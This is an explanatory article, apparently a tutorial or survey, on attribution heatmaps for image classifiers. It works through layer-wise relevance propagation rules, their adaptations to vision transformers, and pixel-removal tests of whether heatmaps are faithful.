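# Attribution heatmaps for image classifiers: whether they are faithful and whom they can serve

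## What an attribution heatmap is and what is asked of it

An attribution heatmap is a coloured overlay on an image. It shows how much each pixel or region counted towards one output of an image classifier, a program that sorts images into classes such as "dog" or "pneumonia". Many papers call it a saliency map. The heatmap is computed after the classifier has been trained, usually without altering the classifier. Stronger colours mark the parts of the image that mattered more. Explaining what "mattered" means starts with how a classifier gets from pixels to an answer.

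### From pixels to a class score

Nearly all the classifiers that people explain this way are neural networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one. Its input is a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 brightness values. The first layer slides 96 filters across the photograph, which is called convolution. Each filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. At each position, the network multiplies the brightness values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. It then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(x, 0), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and sets a negative one to zero. For example, if the inputs are 3 and 2 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is −0.5 and the output is 0. If the first input rises to 5, the sum is 0.5 and so is the output.

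Each filter leaves behind a grid of outputs, a feature map, with high values wherever its pattern occurs. The next layer runs its own filters over those feature maps, and so on up through eight layers. Zeiler and Fergus found that the second layer responded to corners and edges, the third to textures, the fourth to things like dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects. The last layer produces one number for each of 1,000 classes, the class score. For a network of three layers the whole calculation is

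f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where x is the image, each W is a table of weights and each b a list of constants. Nobody picks these numbers by hand. A training procedure adjusts them, here on 1.3 million labelled photographs, until the right class tends to score highest, and any pattern that helps with that can end up in a filter. One of the fifth-layer feature maps responded to grass in the background, whatever stood in front of it.

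A final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Most heatmap methods start from the raw score instead. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) explains that the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fell.

Many of the methods also need the gradient. The gradient of the dog score gives, for each brightness value, the rate at which the score changes when that value changes a little. If the rate for one value is 2, raising that value by 0.01 raises the dog score by about 0.02. In a classifier without ReLUs, the gradient would be the weights, the same for every photograph. With ReLUs, it depends on which units are at zero, so it holds only for images very close to the one being classified.

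### The main kinds of heatmap

Gradient saliency, the method of Simonyan and colleagues, colours each pixel by the size of the class score's gradient with respect to that pixel. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore move the score more than the same change to a dark one. This measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ from how much the pixel contributed to the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the difference with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency gives x no credit, even though raising x from 0 to 2 takes the output from 0 to 1.

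Their remedy is integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline, an input that stands for "nothing there" (often a black image). The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the real image, averages the gradient for each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel's value. In the toy network, as x goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half. The average is ½ and the change is 2, so x gets a credit of 1. The credits always add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline, a property called completeness.

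*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) builds a heatmap from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. It weights each map by its average gradient, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part. The heatmap is coarse, with a grid of 14 by 14 cells in some common networks, but it depends on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmap for each class covers the matching animal.

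Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the top prediction became "tennis ball".

Vision transformers, a newer type of network, cut the image into patches and use attention weights to set how much each patch draws on every other patch. An attention map displays these weights. Attention rollout, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), combines them across layers. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) point out in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that neither map is specific to a class, so a scan gets the same map for "malignant" as for "benign".

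*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the pixels by passing it backwards through the network, layer by layer, under fixed rules. A pixel's share is evidence for the class if it is positive and against the class if it is negative. Heatmaps commonly show positive shares in red and negative shares in blue.

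These methods do not all estimate the same quantity. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method depends on choices that users rarely see: how to represent an absent pixel, what to compare the image with, and which quantity to divide among the features. These choices affect the explanations. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features.

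### Faithful, plausible, useful

A single prediction can have half a dozen different heatmaps, and people who choose among them often confuse three standards. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing a person finds the explanation. The third standard is whether the explanation helps that person do something.

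Suppose nearly every dog in a classifier's training photographs stood on grass, and the classifier learned to detect grass instead of dogs. It gives a photograph of a terrier on a lawn a dog score of 9. Replacing the terrier with more lawn only lowers the score to 8.5, but putting the terrier on a kitchen floor lowers it to 1. A heatmap that outlines the terrier would be plausible but unfaithful, while one that highlights the lawn would be faithful, even though most people would take it for a malfunction.

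Which map is useful depends on the job. A developer who wants to know why the classifier fails indoors needs the lawn map, and the terrier map would mislead them. Someone who wants software to crop dogs out of photographs is better off with the terrier map, because for that purpose a map is good if it highlights the object, whatever the classifier relied on. People do use heatmaps this way. Simonyan and colleagues used gradient saliency to locate objects in a 2013 localisation contest, where their method missed on 46.4% of test images, against 29.9% for the winner.

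A heatmap can help users even if it carries no information about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap over text that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the silly-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were arbitrary. Better user performance is therefore not evidence that a map is faithful. Conversely, Poolpol and colleagues note that a faithful map can be clinically useless if the classifier relies on something unrelated to the disease.

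Their own experiment, on a classifier of breast MRI scans, shows that heatmaps can look equally plausible but differ in faithfulness. For a malignant scan, every class-specific heatmap method they tried highlighted the lesion, so a radiologist might have accepted all of those maps equally. They then masked image patches across the test set, starting with those each method ranked highest, and tracked the classifier's confidence. A lower average confidence means that the method had found patches that mattered to the classifier. The average was 0.34 for Grad-CAM, 0.45 for one of the attention-based methods, and 0.51 when patches were masked in random order. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the exact ranking may not carry over to better classifiers, but it is still fair to measure how faithful a map is to a mediocre one.

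### Why nobody can simply look up the answer

The true contributions in the terrier case were known because the case was made up. For a real classifier, nobody has a list of true contributions to compare a heatmap with, and missing data is only part of the problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there is one unknown per input feature and only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of contributions add up to that prediction.

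Even when we know a function's exact formula, two sensible definitions of "contribution" can give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output goes from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input at every point along the path. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever input comes last gets the credit, so each ends up with ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

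Asking people to mark the right pixels does not help establish whether a heatmap is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. People mark where they think the evidence should be, so comparing a heatmap with their markings measures its plausibility.

That leaves indirect tests, which share the weakness that their results can have more than one cause. If a heatmap highlights the lawn, either the classifier really depends on grass or the method has gone wrong, and a reader can't tell which from the heatmap alone. Experiments that alter the image add a third possible cause. A photograph with a grey hole in it resembles nothing in the training data, and the classifier's score may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues write that no empirical test they could think of separated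 these three sources of error, so they turned to axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have.

Other researchers compare one heatmap with another. Selvaraju and colleagues took occlusion maps as their reference and computed rank correlations over 2,510 images. Grad-CAM scored 0.254 and guided backpropagation, an older gradient method, scored 0.168, so they concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. But 0.254 is weak agreement, and the reference was itself a heatmap that depended on the grey square used to cover parts of the image. Researchers can also build artificial tasks with known answers, though Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, observe that such ground truth rarely exists outside synthetic settings. They also found that rankings of methods on convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers, so methods need to be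 tested again when the type of network changes.

Faithfulness is still worth pursuing despite these problems. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, since an explanation simplifies what it explains, and they recommend asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems the right standard, because a user can learn little from a single counterexample about whether a map is good enough for a given job.

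### Who is looking

A heatmap's job depends on its audience, the people who receive the explanation, and on their role, knowledge and purpose. For example, a classifier might give a chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia.

The classifier's developer wants to know whether the score comes from the lung or from a shortcut, a feature that happened to correlate with the label in the training data. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to check for shortcuts in a classifier that told doctors from nurses. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the training images turned out to be skewed by gender. In those images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers rebalanced the training images, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

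An auditor deciding whether a hospital may use the system would ask whether the same dependence shows up across thousands of X-rays and at other hospitals. A single map is little help with that. The doctor on duty asks where the finding is and whether it is really there. Bach and colleagues had such a reader in mind, a human expert who checks the decision and then examines the highlighted regions more closely. The patient asks why the result came out as it did and what would have to be different for a better one, and probably cannot read an X-ray, even with a heatmap over it. An untrained user of a consumer version asks whether to believe the result this time.

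Even one person can ask several questions about the same image. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a photograph of a husky as an example. "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?" call for different evidence. Fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the animal is a dog and not a cat. Most heatmaps have no label showing which of these questions the colours relate to.

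Attribution heatmaps, with LRP as the leading example, raise two questions. Do they reflect what the classifier computes? And can one map serve developers, auditors, doctors, patients and untrained users, who differ in what they know and what they want from it?

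## Layer-wise relevance propagation, worked through

LRP gives each neuron and pixel a relevance, which is the amount of the class score attributed to it. If the dog score is 9 and a pixel ends up with a relevance of 0.3, that pixel accounts for 0.3 of the 9. The output neuron starts with the whole score. The hard part is deciding how each neuron should split its relevance among the neurons or pixels that feed into it.

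### The basic rule

Before its ReLU, a neuron adds up contributions from the layer below. If neuron i has the output aᵢ and its connection to neuron j has the weight wᵢⱼ, it contributes aᵢwᵢⱼ to j's sum. The basic rule of Bach and colleagues splits j's relevance in proportion to these contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

The fraction is i's contribution to j divided by the sum of all contributions to j, and the outer sum adds up i's shares of relevance from all the neurons it feeds. For each j the fractions add up to 1, so the total relevance in every layer equals the class score. This property is called conservation. If i's contribution has the opposite sign to j's sum, as when i lowers a sum that is still positive, i's share has the opposite sign to j's relevance.

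A network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, is small enough to work by hand:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) = 3

h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) = 1

output = h₁ − h₂ = 2

The output starts with a relevance of 2. Its contributions were 3 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, so h₁ gets 3/2 of the relevance, which is 3, and h₂ gets −1/2 of it, which is −1. Neuron h₁ received 1 from x₁ and 2 from x₂, so its relevance of 3 splits into 1 and 2. Neuron h₂ received 2 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, a sum of 1, so its relevance of −1 splits into −2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The totals are 1 − 2 = −1 for x₁ and 2 + 1 = 3 for x₂, which add up to the output's relevance of 2, as they should.

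The first input, x₁, gets negative relevance because it increases h₂, which lowers the output. The second input, x₂, raises the output by reducing h₂, so its relevance is positive and exceeds the entire score.

### When the basic rule is only a gradient

While both hidden neurons are active, this network computes −x₁ + 1.5x₂, so its gradient is −1 for x₁ and 1.5 for x₂. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives −1 and 3, the same values as the basic rule. This product, gradient times input, is itself a heatmap method that needs no propagation rules.

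The match follows from the basic rule. Suppose that neuron j's relevance equals its output times the gradient of the class score with respect to that output. This is true at the top, where the gradient is 1. The basic rule divides j's relevance by j's sum, which cancels j's output because the two are equal for an active ReLU. Neuron i's relevance is then its own output times its own gradient. An inactive ReLU passes on nothing under either method. The same argument applies at each layer down to the pixels.

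*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) proves that the match holds in networks that use only linear, ReLU and maximum units. It fails for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many newer networks use. For a sum of 1, GELU's output is 0.84 but its slope is 1.08, so the terms don't cancel. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, which uses GELU, the rank correlation between the two kinds of map was only 0.12.

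On older convolutional networks, then, the basic rule has all the faults of a gradient. One is gradient shattering, in which a deep network's gradient varies erratically between nearly identical images. Gibaru and Nyiri added faint noise to photographs, which barely changed the class score of VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. The basic rule's map changed by 1.5%, while maps from other LRP rules changed by about 0.1% or less.

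Conservation is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because some of the class score can go to the network's biases instead of the pixels. Biases are constants that the network adds to its sums, and LRP treats each one as an extra input with the value 1, which receives a share of the relevance like any other input. On 200 photographs, the basic rule conserved VGG-16's class score almost perfectly, but on average 92% of it went to the biases. Half of the pixels had negative relevance, which cancelled most of the positive relevance and left a total of less than a tenth of the class score.

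### Rules with other aims

Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy, and they warn that conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. Their counterexample splits the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For contributions of 3 and −1 and a score of 2, it would give 1.5 to the first input and 0.5 to the second. These values add up to the score, as conservation requires, but the input that lowered the score now counts as evidence for the class.

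The other rules in common use each change the fraction in the basic rule to fix a particular problem.

The epsilon rule limits the large shares that arise when a neuron's inputs sum to nearly zero. If the inputs contribute 2 and −1.99, the sum is 0.01, and even a relevance of 0.01 is split into shares of 2 and −1.99. The rule adds a constant ε to the size of the denominator, which is this sum. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 0.18 and −0.18. They now add up to less than the original 0.01, so some relevance is lost.

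The alpha-beta rule deals with shattering by keeping positive and negative contributions apart:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α zᵢⱼ⁺/zⱼ⁺ + β zᵢⱼ⁻/zⱼ⁻) Rⱼ, with α + β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution aᵢwᵢⱼ, the superscripts + and − denote its positive and negative parts, and zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the totals of those parts at neuron j. Positive and negative contributions can no longer cancel in the denominator. Common choices are α = 2 with β = −1, and α = 1 with β = 0. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions.

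The gamma rule replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, which enlarges the positive weights and leaves the negative ones unchanged. At γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches z-plus. Its purpose is to reduce noise in the map without discarding the negative evidence.

Applied to both layers of the two-input network, the rules give these results:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
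| Basic | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | −0.17 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | −0.30 | 2.30 | 2 |
| Z-plus | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta (2, −1), as usually implemented | −1.33 | 7.33 | 6 |
| Alpha-beta (2, −1), corrected | −2.67 | 4.67 | 2 |

Under the z-plus rule, h₁ receives the whole 2 because it made the only positive contribution to the output, and h₂ receives nothing. h₁ then splits its 2 in the ratio 1 to 2, which gives 0.67 and 1.33. The total is the same as under the basic rule, but x₁ now counts as evidence for the output instead of against it.

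The two alpha-beta rows differ in how they treat h₁, which receives only positive contributions. Gibaru and Nyiri found that the rule assumes every neuron receives both positive and negative ones. The usual software multiplies h₁'s relevance by α = 2 and has nothing to subtract, so h₁ receives a relevance of 4 and passes on 8. Their correction uses the z-plus rule at such neurons.

Changing the inputs helps a little in judging the rows. A small increase in x₁ lowers the output, which fits the basic rule's −1. Setting x₁ to zero leaves the output at 2, because h₁ falls to 2 and h₂ to 0. Neither result supports reading z-plus's +0.67 as the effect of x₁ on the output. That score measures how much x₁ excited the one neuron that favoured the class, and arguably shouldn't be called evidence.

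The difference matters most when someone compares classes. Suppose the network had a second output, h₁ − 2h₂ = 1. The basic rule would give −3 and 4 for it, compared with −1 and 3 for the first output. Z-plus would give 0.33 and 0.67, half its values for the first output. Gibaru and Nyiri found a similar pattern in VGG-16 when they compared how the maps for its top two classes ranked the pixels, ignoring signs. The rank correlation was 0.76 for the basic rule and 1.00 for z-plus. Tests that randomise a network's weights exposed a related weakness in some rules, whose maps barely depend on the later layers.

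Yet z-plus did far better than the basic rule when the same researchers blurred patches of the photographs. They blurred the most relevant patches first, then started again with the least relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves of the classifier's output. A large area means the map separated patches that mattered from patches that didn't. The area was 0.43 for z-plus, 0.05 for the basic rule and about zero for a random map. Z-plus was therefore better at finding important regions, even though its map hardly depends on the class it is supposed to explain. I would not prefer either rule everywhere because of this result, since a map that simply covers the object can do well when only one object is in view.

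### Where the rules come from

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight line, equal to the function's value at that point plus the slope there times the distance from it. Bach and colleagues suggested choosing a root point, an image for which the classifier outputs zero, meaning complete uncertainty. That leaves the score as approximately a sum with one term per pixel. Each term is the slope for that pixel at the root point times the difference between the pixel's value in the image and its value at the root point. They recommended a root point close to the image, but an image can have many.

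*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) applies the expansion to each neuron instead of to the whole network, and derives different propagation rules from different root points. For example, the neuron h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − 0.5x₂) has a root point at (0, 0). Moving from there to the actual input (1, 2) adds 2 × 1 = 2 through x₁ and −0.5 × 2 = −1 through x₂, which is the basic rule's split. The neuron has another root point at (0.5, 2), where the weighted sum is also zero. Moving from there to (1, 2) adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 through x₁ and nothing through x₂, which is the z-plus split.

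So each rule contains an implicit comparison, like the baseline of integrated gradients, except that LRP makes one at every neuron.

Gibaru and Nyiri's theorem generalizes this point. They treat relevance as a flow through the network, like an electric current, so whatever enters a hidden neuron must leave it. The user supplies a reference, which is a number for each connection taken from the network's ordinary calculation. If these numbers don't total zero at any neuron, exactly one flow conserves the class score and follows the reference's proportions at every neuron. Using signed contributions as the reference gives the basic rule, and using only the positive contributions gives z-plus. The theorem does not determine which reference to use, and Gibaru and Nyiri state that it does not guarantee faithfulness either.

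Conservation therefore fixes the total relevance but not how it is divided among the inputs, so it makes little sense to speak of "the" LRP map of an image. A publication that shows an LRP map without naming the rules and their settings omits choices that can reverse the sign of relevance scores.

### Different rules in different layers

Early users of LRP applied one rule throughout the network. Later users began to combine rules. They used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers near the output, the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below, and often, at the input, a "flat" rule that spreads a neuron's relevance evenly over all its inputs. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the final layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers to explain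 classifiers of tissue images.

The rules are mixed because the layers near the output tell classes apart, so negative contributions must be kept there, while shattering causes its problems in the many convolutional layers. On the two-input network, using the basic rule at the output and z-plus below it assigns a relevance of 0 to x₁ and 2 to x₂, which is another division of the same total.

This practice spread because the pictures looked better. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) were the first to measure its effect, in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*. They used two sets of photographs in which people had drawn boxes around the objects: about 10,000 images from Pascal VOC, which often show several kinds of object, and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, each labelled with one class. For each map, they computed the share of positive relevance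 that fell inside the box of the class being explained.

Small objects are the most telling, because a map can hardly miss an object that fills the frame. For objects that covered at most a quarter of the image, the results were:

| Rule | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite (α = 2, flat at the input) | 31% | 40% |
| Basic rule throughout | 24% | 24% |
| Alpha-beta throughout (α = 1) | 16% | 31% |
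| Relevance spread evenly over the image | 10% | 13% |

The composite came first on both datasets. Of the two uniform rules, the basic rule did better on Pascal VOC and alpha-beta did better on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this to a different weakness in each rule. Alpha-beta tends to highlight every object in view, whichever class the user asks about, which is a bigger problem in the crowded Pascal VOC photographs. The basic rule is prone to shattering, which is worse in the deeper network they used for ImageNet (21 layers against 13).

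These percentages measure localisation, which is evidence of faithfulness only if the classifier relies on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or everything else with a plain colour. Covering the object lowered the class score more, especially for small objects. This supports the assumption on average, though not for every image. The study convincingly shows that composite maps separate classes better than maps made with a uniform rule. For a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog with a tiger cat, the uniform rule produced nearly the same map for both animals, while the composite produced clearly different maps.

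Applying the composite's flat rule to more of the lower layers turned a map of fur patterns into a coarse blob over the animal. A researcher can therefore adjust the level of detail to suit a reader without changing the classifier.

### What transformers broke

The basic rule assumes that a neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. A vision transformer also does three things that do not fit this description. It computes attention weights with a softmax, multiplies those weights by values also computed from the image, and applies layer normalisation, which rescales a patch's list of numbers using their own average and spread.

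Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived a rule for each of these from Taylor expansions.

A softmax with two inputs outputs ½ for each even when both inputs are zero, so the inputs cannot account for all of the output. AttnLRP assigns the remaining relevance to an implicit bias. Input xᵢ receives relevance xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where sᵢ is the i-th output and Rᵢ is that output's relevance. For example, inputs of 1 and 0 give outputs of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input receives 0.27, the second receives nothing, and the bias keeps 0.73.

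In the product 3 × 2 = 6, the whole 6 could be attributed to each factor, since the result would be zero if that factor were zero. Gradient times input attributes 6 to each, for a total of 12. AttnLRP attributes half of the 6 to each factor, which is also the Shapley value for a baseline of zero.

Doubling every input to layer normalisation hardly changes the output. A linear approximation at the actual input therefore attributes almost nothing to the inputs, and its bias term absorbs nearly all the relevance. CP-LRP, an earlier adaptation of LRP, avoided this by treating the spread of the inputs as a constant, so that relevance passes through unchanged. Achtibat and colleagues showed that the same rule follows from a Taylor expansion around zero.

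Achtibat and colleagues tested the maps of a standard vision transformer, ViT-B-16, by removing patches in both orders and measuring the area between the curves. AttnLRP scored 6.19, KernelSHAP (which approximates Shapley values by removing many combinations of patches) 4.71, integrated gradients 1.54 and gradient times input 0.80. CP-LRP scored 2.53 in its original form, which uses the epsilon rule in the linear layers, and 6.06 when they used the gamma rule there instead.

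So most of the improvement on images came from an older rule for ordinary layers, and the new treatment of attention added only 0.13. The new rules made a larger difference on text. For predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles, where neither method used the γ rule, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85. Achtibat and colleagues list the choice of γ as an open problem for vision transformers, because accurate maps depend on it.

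### Covering more networks

Every new type of layer still needed its own rule and usually its own software. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) instead defined LRP rules for elementary operations, such as additions and matrix products, which all architectures share. Their system, DynamicLRP, has rules for 47 operations. These covered 99.92% of the 31,465 computational steps in 15 networks, including speech and text models, without network-specific code.

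The main obstacle was that deep-learning software stores only the values it needs to compute gradients. For an addition c = a + b, it needs neither a nor b, because both gradients are 1, but LRP needs both to split c's relevance between them. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a "promise", and continues down the network until it reaches a step whose values the software did store. It then recalculates a and b from those values and completes the split.

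On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 in a patch- or pixel-removal test of the same kind, against 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP library. On ViT-B-16 it tied with AttnLRP at 1.46. Scores depend on the test's setup, so AttnLRP's 1.46 here is not comparable with its earlier 6.19. DynamicLRP ran faster than AttnLRP, at 9.7 steps a second against 6.0, but used more memory, at 1.6 gigabytes against 0.96.

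An operation counts as covered if the software has any rule for it, even a poor one. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance by the absolute values of a and b, which is the kind of division in Bach and colleagues' counterexample. Lee and Millan Arias's transformer result also relied on hand-picked γ values of 130 in the convolutional layer and 0.001 in the linear layers. At γ = 130, negative weights have almost no effect.

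*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) deals with hierarchical vision transformers, which merge neighbouring patches as the image passes through the network. It reduces these networks to four kinds of operation: linear maps, products, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of the data. Each kind has one rule that conserves relevance, so any network built from them also conserves relevance, except for what biases and stabilising constants absorb.

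Nishankar and colleagues also found a failure that nobody would notice by looking at heatmaps. When they ran AttnLRP on five hierarchical networks without rules for the merging steps, the pixels' relevance added up to 3.08 times the class score on one network and to zero on the other four. The most relevant pixel still lay on the object in 80% to 98% of images, which is possible because a map has a brightest point even when its values add up to zero. HiLRP put that point on the object in 96% to 98% of images, and its totals ranged from 0.13 to 0.77 of the class score, a real improvement but still well short of 1. The researchers claim exact conservation only for the patches inside the network, not for the pixels.

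Nishankar and colleagues disagree with Achtibat and colleagues about what conservation requires. In their tests, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance, while CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants, kept 0.82. They conclude that AttnLRP's map is a contrast-enhanced heuristic and not a true division of the score. Achtibat and colleagues regard the bias's share as preserved, since it has gone to a definite place. Both positions are consistent, but the stricter one seems more useful to someone looking at a heatmap, because the bias's share can't be shown on any pixel. However, on an ordinary vision transformer, AttnLRP's brightest pixel hit the object in 78% of images, compared with 70% for CP-LRP.

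HiLRP users still have to choose γ. Nishankar and colleagues set it to 0.25 and acknowledge that localisation depends on it in every network they tried, so the heatmap depends on a choice that the theory does not determine. In the two-input network, γ = 0.25 makes x₁ weak evidence against the output. At γ = 0.5 the relevance of x₁ is exactly zero, and at γ = 1 it is 0.27, which makes x₁ evidence for the output.

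## Removing pixels to test a heatmap

The theory behind LRP doesn't determine which rule or value of γ to use, so researchers mostly choose between heatmaps by experiment. They usually run a removal test, like those that compared the LRP rules, in which they damage the regions a heatmap ranks highest and measure how quickly the class score falls.

### Region perturbation

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, worked this idea out for colour photographs. Their test, region perturbation, has four steps:

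1. Compute a heatmap for the class that the classifier predicts, divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, and rank the squares by their heatmap scores.
2. Fill the highest-ranked square with random colours and record the new class score.
3. Do the same with the next square, leaving the earlier ones as they are, until 100 squares (15.7% of the image) have gone.
4. Subtract each recorded score from the original score, and average these drops over all steps and all images.

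The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. For one image it is

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k = 0, 1, …, L

where L is the number of replacements and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k of them. Suppose a dog score starts at 10 and falls to 6, 5 and 4 in three steps. The drops are 0, 4, 5 and 6, so the AOPC is 3.75. A second heatmap might pick the same three squares in a different order, taking the score to 9, 8 and 4. It ends at the same place, but its AOPC is only 2.25 because it found the important square last.

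Samek and colleagues filled regions with random colours because they wanted to call a region relevant only if damaging it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They repeated the filling ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

They compared gradient saliency, LRP and deconvolution, an older method from Zeiler and Fergus that runs a network's filters in reverse, from the class score back to the pixels. They used 5,040 object photographs from ImageNet and 5,040 scene photographs from each of two other collections, MIT Places and SUN397. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution came second and gradient saliency last. On SUN397, gradient saliency did worse than replacing squares in random order.

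All five researchers had helped to invent LRP, but the test does not rely on LRP's conservation property, and other groups had trained the classifiers. A better objection, which Samek and colleagues raise themselves, is that gradient saliency measures sensitivity to tiny changes, whereas the test destroys whole squares of the image. They also attribute the poor result on SUN397 to the classifier, which was trained on MIT Places and so had less meaningful gradients on photographs from other datasets.

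### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko popularised two related scores in 2018, along with a heatmap method called RISE. For the deletion score, the tester removes pixels from the top of the ranking until none are left, plots the class probability against the share removed, and measures the area under the curve, where a small area is good. For the insertion score, the tester starts from an empty image and restores pixels from the top of the ranking, so a large area is good.

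Both scores need a baseline to replace the missing pixels. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) describe the usual choice as zero for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. They also point out that a ranking can be the best possible at every stage only if the best set of n + 1 pixels always contains the best set of n. If one pixel does best alone but two others do best as a pair, no ranking can be best for both one pixel and two.

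The two scores can disagree completely. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) computed both for 3,000 ImageNet photographs, using a baseline of zero. On VGG16, integrated gradients had the best deletion score of eleven established methods (0.039) and the worst insertion score (0.098). Grad-CAM scored 0.102 on deletion and 0.453 on insertion. This is probably because integrated gradients puts its high values on scattered pixels. Removing them disrupts the whole photograph, but adding them to a black image doesn't produce anything recognizable.

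### The test on a two-input network

The network used earlier to work through LRP shows how much the test result depends on the baseline. Its inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and its output is 2. Setting x₁ to 0 leaves the output unchanged, although the basic rule gave x₁ a relevance of −1 and z-plus gave it 0.67. Setting x₂ to 0 lowers the output to −1. This drop of 3 equals the relevance the basic rule gave x₂, while z-plus gave it only 1.33.

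Region perturbation would miss this difference because it uses only the heatmap's ranking of the inputs. Both maps rank x₂ first, so both get the same AOPC.

Zero is also only one possible replacement. Setting x₁ to 3 lowers the output to 0, and setting x₂ to 3 raises it to 3.5. The AOPC over both replacements is then:

| Order of replacement | Baseline of 0 | Baseline of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ first, as in both LRP maps | 1.67 | −0.33 |
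| x₁ first | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The LRP order performs better than the opposite order with a baseline of 0 but worse with a baseline of 3, although the network and the maps are the same.

### Retraining after removal

The main objection to all these tests is that the class score may fall only because the classifier was not trained on images with this kind of damage, such as a grey hole in a photograph.

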